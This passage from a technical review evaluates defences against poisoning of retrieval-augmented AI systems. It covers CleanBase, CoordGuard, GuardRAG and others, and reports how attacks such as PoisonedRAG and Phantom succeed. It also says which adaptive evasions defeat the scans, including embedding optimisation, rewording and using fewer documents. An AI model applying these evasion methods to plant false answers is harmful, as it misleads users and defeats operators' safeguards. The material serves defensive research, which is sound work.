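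The researchers therefore used the bursts only to choose which reviewers to examine. They assumed that a burst tends to contain mostly fake reviewers or mostly honest ones, so they linked reviewers in the same burst. They combined those links with facts about each reviewer, such as the share of reviews that came from verified purchases and how similar the reviews were to one another. Of 4,465 reviewers with more than one review, the method labelled 508 as fake and 794 as honest, and put the rest in a mixed category.

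Three employees of an online shopping site checked 50 reviewers the method had labelled fake and 50 it had labelled honest. On average, they judged 38 of the first group and one of the second to be fake. A version that used the links and verified purchases but not the other facts did worse, with 28 of 50. A standard clustering method that used the other facts without the links got 14 of 50, barely more than the 12 judged fake among reviewers it had labelled honest. Appearing in the same burst was therefore useful evidence, but only in combination with other information. Nobody had checked the full set, so the share of all fake reviewers that the method caught is unknown.

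Ye and colleagues had no reliable labels either, so they examined the products that their method ranked as most suspicious. One was a game app whose rating had fallen below three stars. It then received four waves of four- and five-star reviews, seven weeks apart, mostly from new accounts and often with the same wording. Tracking the average rating detected the first two waves, while tracking the number of positive reviews detected all four. The method also flagged a harmless burst of reviews for an app that makes the sound of a whip. The burst began the day after the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory* featured the app.

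Unlike the other researchers, Li, Fei and colleagues had a large dataset from Dianping in which the site's own filter had marked the fake reviews. Their method used only when each person posted. It learned separate patterns for honest and fake reviewers, including how quickly they posted when active and how they switched between activity and inactivity. It identified fake reviewers more accurately than methods based on wording and other behaviour. It also detected 85% of "raised" accounts, whose owners use them normally for months to gain a good reputation before posting fake reviews. However, Dianping's filter combines over 100 algorithms and may itself use timing, in which case the researchers' method partly learned to imitate the filter. The method also needs a history of posts from each account, and a website that an attacker sets up for one document has no such history.

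Some manipulation produces no clear burst. In *On the Temporal Dynamics of Opinion Spamming*, K C and Mukherjee (2016) followed 70 popular Chicago restaurants on Yelp over five years and counted as fake any review that Yelp had filtered out. At 49 of them, fake positive reviews began within months of the first review and continued at a steady rate.

### How far the evidence applies to knowledge bases

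Fake-review campaigns are often much larger than a poisoning campaign needs to be. Ye and colleagues cite a calculation that raising a product's average rating by half a star takes at least one fake review for every seven genuine ones, so a product with 700 genuine reviews would need at least 100 fakes. One film app in their study received more than 4,000 reviews in the week of a suspected campaign. An attacker poisoning a knowledge base doesn't have to shift an average, so six high-ranking documents can be enough whether the topic has 200 genuine documents or 2,000. Results from fake-review studies therefore probably overstate how well burst detection would work on knowledge bases, especially for busy topics.

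There is little direct evidence on detecting poisoning from bursts of arrivals. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) proposes watching for a rarely retrieved document that the system suddenly starts retrieving often. This would detect a burst of retrievals rather than arrivals, and Thornton didn't test it because doing so requires records from a system in long-term use. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included sudden bursts of poison in its experiments on knowledge bases that take in documents continuously, but its detector examined each document's content and source, not the arrival rate. The paper also points out that other researchers have tested poisoning defences on collections that were fixed or built in batches. Such collections have no natural arrival times for a burst detector to use.

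Xu and colleagues assumed that poison makes up between 0.1% and 5% of new documents. In the example knowledge base, that would be 20 to 1,000 poisoned documents a day. A detector could do well on attacks of that size and still miss a campaign of six documents.

An operator can partly evaluate the test before an attack. Running it on a year of stored first-seen times would show how many alarms ordinary activity causes, and on which topics. The operator would still need to check those alarms, since the stored year may include a campaign that nobody noticed. Repeatedly adding six invented arrivals to a randomly chosen topic and day would show how often the test catches a campaign of that size.

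## Scanning the knowledge base for clusters of similar documents

Six poisoned documents that arrive a week apart are hard to find by counting arrivals, but they all have to support the same false answer. A defender can therefore look for them by comparing the text or embeddings of stored documents instead of their metadata.

*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that checking each new document by itself fails against coordinated documents. In the paper's attack, about ten short passages, each acceptable by itself, fill all ten places in the retrieved set for a question. The attacker doesn't need more passages for a larger knowledge base, because the passages only have to outrank the documents closest to that question.

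### Near-duplicate filters

The simplest comparison is a search for exact copies, which did nothing to stop the attack by Zou and colleagues because GPT-4 had written each false passage separately. A near-duplicate filter also finds documents that differ by a few words. It measures the overlap between two documents:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of words, or of short runs of words or characters, in the two documents. The top of the fraction is the number of items in both sets, and the bottom is the number in either. If two passages have 60 distinct words each and share 40 of them, the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5.

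A knowledge base of 2 million documents has 2 trillion pairs, so filters use a shortcut called MinHash. The version in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) breaks each document into overlapping runs of five characters. It applies 112 different hash functions to every run and keeps the smallest result from each function. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals their overlap J. The filter divides the 112 results into 14 bands of eight and compares two documents only if they match on all eight results in at least one band, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴. That is 92% for an overlap of 0.8, 21% for 0.6 and 0.1% for 0.3. The filter then groups the pairs with an estimated overlap of at least 0.8 and keeps one document from each group.

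A match is weak evidence of an attack, because honest documents often have copies. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that removing exact copies from an open language model's training data eliminated 66% of the documents, and a near-duplicate filter then removed 24% of the rest. The amount of copying varies between collections. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) used the same crawler and filter settings for two languages, and the filter removed 22.4% of the Armenian documents but only 0.9% of the Russian ones. In a collection for testing AI search, *CMASS* (2026) found that the largest groups of exact copies were mostly website boilerplate and pages whose text the software had failed to extract.

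These false matches do little harm, since the filter keeps one copy of everything. The bigger problem is that it catches little of the poison. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested a filter that removes exact copies and documents with nearly identical embeddings. It missed 67.8% of Zou and colleagues' poisoned passages, all of which began with the target question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted that question, the filter missed 98.9%.

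The shared question also affects tests of other detectors. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used poisoned passages containing the target question. Real attackers may leave the question out, and in Kumar and Sahaym's knowledge base of 24,295 documents, the system still retrieved 93% of the poisoned passages that lacked it.

### Reworded campaigns

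Lee and Kim designed their benchmark of reworded campaigns to defeat filters based on wording. If the six passages in a group shared too many words, a language model rewrote them. A larger model then checked that enough of the passages supported the false answer. The benchmark has 2,982 such groups. The average overlap between passages in a group is 0.32 and the highest is 0.60. Lee and Kim also made groups of near-identical copies for comparison.

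| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The first row follows from how Lee and Kim built the groups, since they discarded any with an overlap above 0.60. It shows that an attacker can easily get under such a threshold by asking a language model for another version.

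Rewording changes a passage's words much more than its meaning, so an embedding threshold of 0.95 still catches most of the reworded groups. But the last column counts pairs of passages, and each document in the example knowledge base can be paired with 199 others on its topic. If 1.8% of those pairs exceed the threshold, a typical honest document has three or four false matches. If the matches fell at random, 97% of honest documents would have at least one. Documents on a real topic are probably less alike than Lee and Kim's pairs, so the true figure may be lower, but flagging every document with one close match clearly isn't practical.

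Requiring three documents that all match one another helps a lot. At the same 1.8% match rate, about 11% of honest documents would belong to such a group if matches were random. Two documents that both closely resemble a third usually resemble each other, so real matches tend to cluster and the 11% is only a rough guide.

### How CleanBase works

CleanBase, the detector by Jin and colleagues, requires groups of at least three and calculates its threshold from the knowledge base itself. It works in three steps:

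1. Compute an embedding for every document and link each document to the 10 others with the highest cosine similarity. Two documents have a link if either is among the other's 10 nearest.
2. Take a random half of the links and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities. Delete every link that doesn't exceed τ = μ + 2.5σ.
3. Find every clique, meaning a group of three or more documents that all have links to one another, and flag every document in it.

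Suppose the links in the example knowledge base have a mean similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which puts the threshold at 0.90. If the six poisoned documents all have a similarity of 0.93 to one another, CleanBase keeps all 15 links between them and flags all six. If the attacker rewrites one so that its similarity to the others is 0.88, CleanBase flags the other five and misses that one. If the attacker lowers the similarity of every pair to 0.88, CleanBase misses all six.

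Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase without each of its steps. When they skipped the first step and calculated a threshold from randomly chosen pairs, CleanBase flagged 25.6% of the honest documents in FiQA, a financial dataset. Most random pairs concern unrelated subjects, so they rarely show how similar two honest documents on the same subject can be. On Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, this version left 2.34 billion links, too many to search for cliques.

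Skipping the second step was far worse, with CleanBase flagging 99.5% of honest documents on NQ and 99.7% on FiQA. Every document has nearest neighbours, even if they aren't very close, and some of those neighbours are usually neighbours of each other. Without the threshold, CleanBase can't distinguish these ordinary groups from unusually tight ones.

For the third step, the researchers tried a standard method that looks for areas with many links instead of complete cliques. On NQ, both methods flagged 1.8% of honest documents, but the standard method missed 16.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with 9.6% for CleanBase. The standard method can overlook a group as small as a five-document campaign.

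The paper also proves upper limits on both error rates, but the limit on false positives is too loose to be useful. It depends on p, the chance that two documents not from the same campaign have a similarity above the threshold. The paper suggests that p is below 0.01, but at 0.01 the formula gives a limit far above 100% for NQ's 2.68 million documents. The limit would be informative only if p were around one in a million. The proof also assumes that similarities are independent, which is unrealistic for documents on the same subject. Given these problems, the case for CleanBase depends on its experiments.

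### Results on six datasets

Jin and colleagues tested nine attacks on six datasets that range in size from 5,183 scientific documents to 5.4 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives averages across the datasets.

| Attack | Poisoned documents missed | Lowest and highest by dataset | Attack success without CleanBase | With CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks that insert an instruction to give the false answer | 0–2.0% | 0% and 6.2% | 75–85% | 5–8% |
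| GASLITEing: a fixed message plus text optimised to match target questions | 0% | 0% and 0% | 74% | 0% |
| PoisonedRAG with a copied question | 5.7% | 0% and 13.0% | 53% | 8% |
| Phantom: documents that appear when a question contains a trigger | 16.5% | 0.4% and 34.4% | 40% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG with optimised text | 34.2% | 0.2% and 72.6% | 58% | 30% |

CleanBase's best result was against PoisonedRAG with a copied question on HotpotQA, where it cut the attack success rate from 97% to 6%. Part of that 6% probably isn't due to poison, since only 1% of the documents retrieved after cleaning were poisoned and the language model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake.

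The last row is the most worrying. In this version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker has the embedding model and replaces the copied question with text optimised to bring each document close to that question. The attacker optimises each document separately, which makes them less similar to one another even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade CleanBase. On NQ, CleanBase missed 72.6% of the poisoned documents, and the attack still succeeded 73% of the time, down from 91%.

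Comparing documents with each other, as CleanBase does, worked better than inspecting each one for hidden instructions. Against PoisonedRAG with a copied question, a detector called DataSentinel missed 98.4% of the poisoned documents because they contain false statements but no instructions. Another detector, PromptGuard, missed 35.6% and also flagged 27.9% of legitimate documents. CleanBase was also faster, scanning FiQA's 57,638 documents in one minute, while PromptGuard took 13 minutes and DataSentinel about ten hours.

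CleanBase's results depend heavily on the embedding model. On NQ, with a copied question, it missed 9.6% of poisoned documents using Contriever-msmarco, 41.6% using the related Contriever and 92.6% using ANCE. The ranking differed on FiQA, where Contriever missed none, Contriever-msmarco 4.4% and ANCE 25.8%. The similarity measure also mattered. Replacing cosine similarity with the dot product, which also depends on the magnitude of each embedding, raised the misses on NQ from 9.6% to 91.4%.

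A model that is good at search may not be good at finding campaigns. To choose a model, an operator can write harmless test campaigns on different topics, add them to a copy of the knowledge base and measure how many each model finds. The test campaigns should leave out the copied question, because including it may make the scan look better than it is.

### Honest documents that look alike

CleanBase flagged an average of 1.9% of honest documents, ranging from 0.1% on the scientific dataset SciFact to 4.0% on HotpotQA. The 1.8% it flagged on NQ amounts to about 48,000 documents. CleanBase removes every document in a group of similar ones, rather than keeping one copy as a near-duplicate filter does, so the information they contain may disappear from the knowledge base.

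Jin and colleagues first tested how cleaning affected retrieval on up to 500 ordinary questions per dataset. The system retrieved 53.9% of the relevant documents before cleaning and 53.6% after. But few of those questions were likely to depend on a removed document, so the researchers added a harder test. They pooled the honest documents that CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel wrongly flagged and sampled up to 500 per dataset. For each sampled document, GPT-4o-mini wrote a question that the document could answer. The system retrieved 93.8% of these source documents before cleaning and 85.0% after.

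Most of the pool came from the other detectors' mistakes, so this test still understates the damage to questions that rely on documents CleanBase removed. On NQ, for example, PromptGuard flagged 35.9% of honest documents and CleanBase flagged 1.8%, so CleanBase had removed at most about 5% of the pool. The system could no longer retrieve a question's source if CleanBase had removed it.

The average answer score barely changed, from 83.4 to 82.8 out of 100. Jin and colleagues attribute such small losses to redundancy, since other documents contain the same facts. But the score measures the embedding similarity between the system's answer and a reference answer, and an answer with the wrong date can be very similar to one with the right date. With PromptGuard, the system retrieved only 10.3% of the source documents, yet the score fell only to 73.8. Redundancy may explain some of this, but a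 score that changes so little can't show that the answers were still correct. It is also weak evidence that answers would hold up in a company knowledge base with only one page on each policy.

Official records and form letters could be especially prone to false matches, because different records on the same printed form can look alike. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a search tool for journalists that treats two pages as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.92. On a release of 2.7 million pages, it found 86% of the duplicates, but only 28% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. Wikipedia articles written from a template can also look alike, and *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) filters them out by their overlap.

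Too many copies can also make CleanBase miss attacks, because they raise its threshold. Suppose half the links join exact copies, with a similarity of 1, and the other half have a similarity of 0.70. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the threshold is 1.23. No cosine similarity can exceed 1, so CleanBase would flag nothing. An operator with a raw web crawl should therefore filter out near-duplicates before running CleanBase.

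### Attackers who adapt to the scan

Jin and colleagues tried three ways of evading CleanBase. In the first, the attacker knows the method but not its settings, and uses GPT-4o-mini to reword the poisoned documents so that they differ as much as possible. According to the prompt in the paper's appendix, the model rewrites one sentence, the target question, which all the documents shared. CleanBase still caught most of the poisoned documents, but the average share it missed rose from 5.7% to 20.3%, and on NQ from 9.6% to 41.4%.

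In the second, the attacker also has the embedding models and optimises the documents to be similar to the question but dissimilar to one another. CleanBase missed 96.1% of these documents on average and all of them on the three largest datasets.

The third way is to add fewer documents. One or two can't form a group of three, so CleanBase gives no protection against them. On FiQA, cutting a campaign from five documents to two reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 29%. Some attacks lose less effectiveness when they use fewer documents. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports success rates of 57.5% and 54.8% on two datasets with one poisoned document per question.

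Jin and colleagues argue that these results demonstrate robustness, because an attacker who evades CleanBase also becomes less successful. The average attack success rates partly support this:

| Version of PoisonedRAG | Without CleanBase | With CleanBase |
|---|---|---|
| Copied question | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| Reworded to evade CleanBase | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| Optimised text | 48.8% | 29.5% |
| Optimised to evade CleanBase | 38.7% | 37.3% |

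The 29.5% comes from the main tests, where the same attack succeeded 58.3% of the time without CleanBase, so the third row isn't an exact comparison.

The argument holds up fairly well for the reworded attack. Adapting raises the attacker's success rate from 8.3% to 20.0%, which is still far below the 52.7% possible without the detector. The argument is much weaker for the optimised attack. CleanBase reduces the success rate of the evasive version by only 1.4 points, and on HotpotQA the attack succeeds 77% of the time with or without it. Evasion does make the attack less effective, since the evasive version succeeds less often than the original even with no detector. But the detector catches almost nothing, so it is misleading to call it "robust" against this attack.

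The lower success rate may also reflect a weakness of this particular attack. The share of retrieved documents that were poisoned fell from 95.3% to 72.6% after the change, so the optimisation made the documents less similar partly by making them worse matches for the question. A better method might avoid this. Six embeddings can each have a similarity of 0.9 to the question and only 0.77 to one another, well below the 0.90 threshold in the earlier example. An attacker would still have to find readable text that produces those embeddings, which is harder than finding the embeddings themselves. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the evasive version succeeded slightly more often than the original when there was no detector, at 20% compared with 17%.

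Varying the wording can also help an attacker. In Lee and Kim's test, reworded passages produced the false answer nearly six times as often as near-identical copies. The copies still usually kept the model from answering correctly. It declined to answer 38.2% of the time and gave some other wrong answer 41.4% of the time. The test used only one model and 500 questions, and the copies were an extreme case, so rewording probably has a smaller advantage over ordinary campaigns.

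Li and colleagues found a similar effect when poisoned passages used different arguments to support the same false answer. The attack success rate rose from 55.8% to 67.8%. However, the passages' embeddings remained close together because all the passages discussed the subject of the question. Varying the words or arguments can therefore make a campaign more persuasive, but the attacker has to change the embeddings themselves to hide it from a scan based on them.

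Evading the scan is easiest for an attacker who knows which embedding model it uses. In Jin and colleagues' adaptive tests, the same model handled both retrieval and scanning, so optimising documents against the retrieval model also optimised them against the scan. An operator could scan with a different model and keep the choice of model secret. The researchers didn't test whether this would stop the optimised attack, and the second model would also need to detect campaigns well in that particular knowledge base.

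## Checking the documents a query retrieves

An operator can wait for a question and compare only the five or ten documents the system retrieves for it, instead of scanning the whole knowledge base. This check covers exactly what the model is about to read. It takes a fraction of a second and also works for systems that search the live web and have no collection to scan. But five documents are a very small sample for judging what is normal for a topic.

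### When agreement misleads

One defence is to trust whatever most of the retrieved documents support. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, so a false document can't affect how the model reads the others. ReliabilityRAG works out which documents contradict each other and keeps the largest set without contradictions. Both have mathematical guarantees, but these hold only when the corruption among the retrieved documents is limited.

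A small campaign can exceed those limits. Li and colleagues wrote three poisoned passages for each of 1,000 questions from the NQ dataset, and the system retrieved five passages per question. Over four runs, at least one poisoned passage reached the top five 94.1% of the time, and all three, enough for a majority, did so 52.9% of the time. The setup helped the attacker because the researchers added the poisoned passages directly to the 50 candidates chosen by a keyword search. When the passages were instead in the knowledge base and had to get through the keyword search too, the figures fell to 76.6% and 19.9%.

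The two defences weakened as more poison got through. Against either one, the attack success rate was 22.8% with one poisoned passage in the top five, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. The results were identical because, with short answers, both methods choose the most common answer. Overall, they reduced attack success only from 57.6% to 51.2%, while accuracy on questions with no poison fell from 32.8% to 21.6%. (The attack success rates from this study count only questions for which the system retrieved at least one poisoned passage.)

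Two poisoned passages out of five can be the largest group that agrees, even though they are not a majority. If one honest passage gives the right answer, another mentions a different name and the third doesn't address the question, two passages support the attacker's answer and only one supports the right one.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline, using ten retrieved documents and 100 questions per dataset. On NQ with Llama-2-13B, raising the number of poisoned documents from three to five increased attack success from 30% to 76% against RobustRAG and from 14% to 30% against ReliabilityRAG. With GPT-4o, attack success against RobustRAG rose only from 24% to 30%.

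### How CoordGuard works

Li and colleagues propose a detector called CoordGuard, which treats a close group of relevant documents as a possible campaign. Let sᵢ be the cosine similarity between document i and the question, and Sᵢⱼ the similarity between documents i and j. CoordGuard then works in four steps:

1. Weight the similarity of each pair by the relevance of its less relevant member: Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × min(sᵢ, sⱼ). Two documents that are alike but have little to do with the question get a low value.
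2. Normalise the values for this question: Zᵢⱼ = (Wᵢⱼ − median) / MAD. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their own median. Unlike a standard deviation, it changes little if a few values are extreme.
3. Link every pair with Z above 1. Documents that connect to one another, directly or through other documents, form a group.
4. Score each group C as D × R × log(1 + |C|), where D is the average similarity between its documents, R their average similarity to the question and |C| their number.

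CoordGuard's stricter mode removes the highest-scoring group whenever any group exists. Its milder mode removes that group only if the score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets using honest questions. Both modes keep any other groups.

Suppose a system retrieves three poisoned documents, each with a similarity of 0.90 to the question, and two honest ones, A and B, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.70. The ten pairs might look like this:

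| Pair | Similarity | Lower relevance | Weighted value | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisoned documents (3 pairs) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 1.87 |
| Poisoned document and A (3 pairs) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 | 0 |
| Poisoned document and B (3 pairs) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.525 | −1.00 |
| A and B (1 pair) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.560 | −0.70 |

The median is 0.640 and the MAD is 0.115. Only the poisoned pairs exceed 1, so the three poisoned documents form the only group. Its score is 0.95 × 0.90 × log 4, or about 1.19. CoordGuard removes these documents and passes A and B to the model.

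The normalisation also makes false alarms almost unavoidable in the stricter mode. By definition, about half of all pairs lie at least one MAD from the median, and some of these are usually above it. Suppose the ten pairs formed by five honest documents have weighted values spread evenly from 0.51 to 0.60. The median is 0.555 and the MAD is 0.025, so the top two pairs, at 0.59 and 0.60, exceed the limit of 0.58. CoordGuard finds a group and removes two or three documents, although nothing about them is unusual. In the experiments, the stricter mode removed documents for 92% of poisoned questions and 90% of honest ones, and on average it removed about half of the five passages.

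### What filtering gains and costs

Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard with two embedding models, e5 and Contriever, and with Qwen2.5-7B as the model that answers.

| Method | Accuracy without poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| CoordGuard, stricter mode, e5 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, stricter mode, Contriever | 25.4% | 21.1% |
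| CoordGuard, milder mode, Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |

The stricter mode with e5 stops most of the attacks but also removes most of the benefit of retrieval. The model answers 15.5% of the questions correctly without any documents, and retrieval adds 17.3 points. The filter removes 13.6 of those points, or nearly four-fifths. The milder mode loses only 1.3 points but stops far fewer attacks. A fair comparison of the modes uses the two Contriever rows, because the embedding model also affects the results.

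For the milder mode in the table, the researchers chose a threshold that 20% of honest questions exceed. No threshold separates attacked questions from honest ones well. Across seven embedding models, a randomly chosen attacked question scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one only 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold that flagged 10% of honest questions, CoordGuard intervened on only 51% of attacked ones.

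The choice of documents to remove matters more than the number removed. Removing the same number of passages at random left attack success at 46.9%, compared with 13.8% for CoordGuard on the same questions. Simply removing the largest group gave 14.4%, so the exact scoring formula matters much less. The protection also carried over to another dataset, HotpotQA, where the stricter mode reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

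The larger loss on NQ came mainly from questions that relied on a single source of evidence. They made up 80% of the honest questions where filtering reduced accuracy, and for these CoordGuard removed the only group of passages that supported the answer. Near-duplicates accounted for just 1%, so removing copies first wouldn't help. Losing single-source evidence is a serious problem for a company knowledge base in which one manual covers each product. If the defender has stored the parent document of each chunk, it can recognise such a group as parts of one manual. But it can't safely exempt every group with a single parent, since an attacker could put all the poisoned passages in one document.

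Stopping the false answer usually doesn't restore the right one. Among questions whose answers the attack had changed, the stricter mode led to the correct answer 21.0% of the time and to a different wrong answer 60.8% of the time. Replacing the removed documents with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40.2%, but the replacements in that test were always free of poison. When the researchers put the removed documents back among the replacements, the attacker's answer returned in 75.9% of cases.

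### Too few poisoned documents, or too many

CoordGuard is weakest against a single poisoned document, because there is no other poisoned document to group it with. In a test that kept each question and its honest evidence fixed, attack success in the stricter mode was 21.3% with one poisoned document, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. The rate for a single document was well below the 48.4% without a defence. CoordGuard must therefore have removed many lone poisoned documents, presumably because they resembled honest documents on the same subject and were grouped with them. If the honest documents link only to one another, CoordGuard removes them and leaves the poisoned one.

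An attacker can also succeed by flooding the retrieved set. If all five retrieved documents are poisoned, any that remain after CoordGuard removes one group are poisoned too. When the researchers added five poisoned passages per question instead of three, attack success in the stricter mode rose from 17.9% to 38.3%. Retrieving 20 documents reduced the success of a three-passage attack to 10.3%, but CoordGuard then removed an average of 15.8 of the 20, and accuracy without poison fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

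Li and colleagues also tried several ways to disguise a campaign of three:

| Change to the attack | Attack success without a defence | With CoordGuard's stricter mode |
|---|---|---|
| Passages written to be less alike | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Passages chosen for a low CoordGuard score | 58.8% | 21.9% |
| Passages chosen for a low score and for misleading the model | 74% | 22.5% |
| Same false answer, different invented evidence | 67.8% | 14.4% |

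Making the passages less alike worked best for attackers. Choosing passages with low scores helped only slightly against the stricter mode, raising attack success from 18.0% to 21.9%. This selection was more effective against a milder mode with a very high threshold, where CoordGuard intervened on 13% of attacked questions, down from 33%, and attack success reached 50.5%.

Varying the invented evidence didn't hide the campaign. Groups formed for 94.4% of questions even when each of the three passages supported a different wrong answer. CoordGuard therefore detects documents that are close to the question and to each other, whether or not they agree. As a result, attackers can't easily evade it by varying the argument, but honest documents about the same person or event often trigger it too.

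The attackers in these tests chose among passages that a language model had already written. None optimised the text against the complete system, as the attackers who defeated CleanBase did, so the results don't show how well CoordGuard would resist such an attack. The largest model that Li and colleagues used to answer questions has nine billion parameters, and larger models may react differently to poisoned or missing documents.

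### Which documents to remove

Other defences also group the retrieved documents, but they disagree about which ones are suspicious.

| Method | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CoordGuard | The highest-scoring linked group of two or more | A lone poisoned document, or honest evidence from one source |
| GuardRAG | The most suspicious cluster of three or more | One or two poisoned documents, or honest paraphrases |
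| TrustRAG, first stage | The denser of two clusters | A lone poisoned document |
| GRADA | Documents that least resemble the others | Several poisoned documents that resemble one another |
| SeCon-RAG, as Li and colleagues ran it | The less coherent of two clusters | A coherent campaign |

GuardRAG is the closest to CoordGuard. It retrieves ten documents instead of five and removes near-duplicates, then repeatedly merges the closest documents into clusters until the remaining ones are farther apart than a cutoff. To set the cutoff, it finds each document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and takes the midpoint of the largest gap. If the cutoff is above 0.702, it forms no clusters. Otherwise, it scores each cluster of at least three documents by relevance, size and compactness, and removes the highest-scoring one.

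Two cases from Jiao and colleagues show how much depends on that gap. The first question was which award voters gave the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel in 1992. The five poisoned documents were at distances of 0.32 to 0.36 from their nearest neighbours, and the other five were at 0.61 to 0.95. The midpoint of the gap was 0.486, and GuardRAG removed only the five poisoned documents. The second question was which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. The distances were 0.35 to 0.41 for the five poisoned documents, 0.31 to 0.57 for four honest ones and 0.82 for an apartment listing. The largest gap therefore separated the listing from the other nine documents. Its midpoint of 0.697 was just under the limit, so GuardRAG removed all nine and left the model with only the listing. The model still answered correctly, but the listing did not support its answer.

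In the main tests, five poisoned passages in the style of Zou and colleagues succeeded between 0.8% and 8.0% of the time, depending on the dataset, averaged over six models. GuardRAG removed 3% to 10% of the honest documents. When the researchers added honest paraphrases of correct passages to sets without poison, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest documents, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on the original sets.

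Jiao and colleagues tried to evade GuardRAG by dividing five poisoned passages into groups of three and two with different content. GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. Since it removes only one cluster per question, the two groups must nearly always have merged, so the result is weak evidence of how GuardRAG would handle a campaign that forms two clusters. In a stronger test, the attacker wrote 15 passages and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the poisoned documents, and attack success was 23%, compared with 77% without a defence.

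*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also removes a dense group, but it always divides the retrieved documents into two clusters. Before removing a cluster, it compares the wording of the documents inside, to avoid discarding legitimate documents along with a single poisoned one. In a second stage, the model writes out information about the question from its training, compares it with the remaining documents and discards those that conflict. With one poisoned document per HotpotQA question, the first stage reduced attack success only from 68% to 54%, while both stages together reduced it to 13%.

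The second stage depends on the model knowing the subject. The model in that test, Mistral Nemo, answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions without any documents. Li and colleagues ran TrustRAG with a model that could answer only 15.5% of their questions without documents. Adding the second stage reduced attack success from 31.3% to 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy without poison from 29.9% to 21.7%. The second stage would probably help even less with facts that are absent from a model's training data.

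Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the opposite assumption, that a poisoned document resembles the question but not the honest documents. GRADA retrieves ten documents and links each pair with this weight:

weight = max(similarity − α × (sum of both documents' similarities to the question), 0)

Here α is 0.4. GRADA then ranks the documents with a version of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. A document scores highly if it has strong links to other high-scoring documents, and GRADA passes the top five to the model. With one poisoned document per question, GRADA reduced attack success from 55.7% to 3.0% on NQ and from 59.0% to 10.0% on HotpotQA. Accuracy without poison rose slightly on NQ but fell from 64.3% to 50.0% on HotpotQA.

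When a query retrieves several poisoned documents, GRADA can rank them above the clean ones. In the five-document example above, its formula gives each of the three poisoned documents a total link weight of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for A and 0.53 for B, so all three rank first. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens when most of the retrieved documents are poisoned. They tested only one poisoned document per question because they expected a clustering step to merge repeated poison beforehand. Li and colleagues ran GRADA without such a step against their three-passage attack, and GRADA did better than the example suggests. The attack succeeded 24.5% of the time when the ranking excluded relevance to the question and 35.2% when it gave relevance full weight, compared with 15.3% against CoordGuard.

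*SeCon-RAG* shows most clearly how keeping the wrong group of documents can help an attacker. Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed it to remove documents that lie very close to the centre of a cluster and also differ from a small set of verified documents. Their step-by-step algorithm does this, but their equations, read literally, remove the loosely clustered documents and keep the tight ones. Li and colleagues describe SeCon-RAG as keeping the more self-consistent of two clusters, and in their test the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time. In the five-document example, the three poisoned documents have an average similarity of 0.95 and the two honest ones 0.80, so a rule that keeps the more coherent group would give the model only the poisoned documents.

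Si and colleagues report much better results for SeCon-RAG. On HotpotQA, attack success fell from 98.2% to 3.6% under the heaviest poisoning they tested. But SeCon-RAG also has the model judge whether each document left after filtering is trustworthy. In a similar test, attack success was 56% without this second stage and 25% without the filtering stage, so the model's judgement of content contributed more to the good results than clustering did.

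### What retrieval logs add

All these comparisons are more informative with a record of earlier questions. *RADAR*, by Chen, Lyu and colleagues, adds a memory of past evidence to a graph-based filter so that the filter can resist sudden attacks but still accept real changes. A simpler option is to record how often the system retrieves each document and for which questions.

Thornton used such counts to look for documents that surface mainly for sensitive questions, such as how to bypass a company's login system. The measure for a document d is:

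QPD(d) = sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + ordinary retrievals)

A document's query pattern differential (QPD) is 0.9 if the system retrieved it for 18 sensitive questions and two ordinary ones. The operator has to decide which questions are sensitive before calculating the score. In Thornton's tests, the poisoned documents came in pairs, one mostly harmless and the other containing the malicious instructions. Neither was supposed to appear in the results for ordinary questions.

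Thornton tested the measure on two collections, one of security questions and answers and the other of Wikipedia articles. Recall is the share of poisoned items that the measure detected when it flagged 0.01% of honest ones.

| Collection | Documents | Recall | Reported alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
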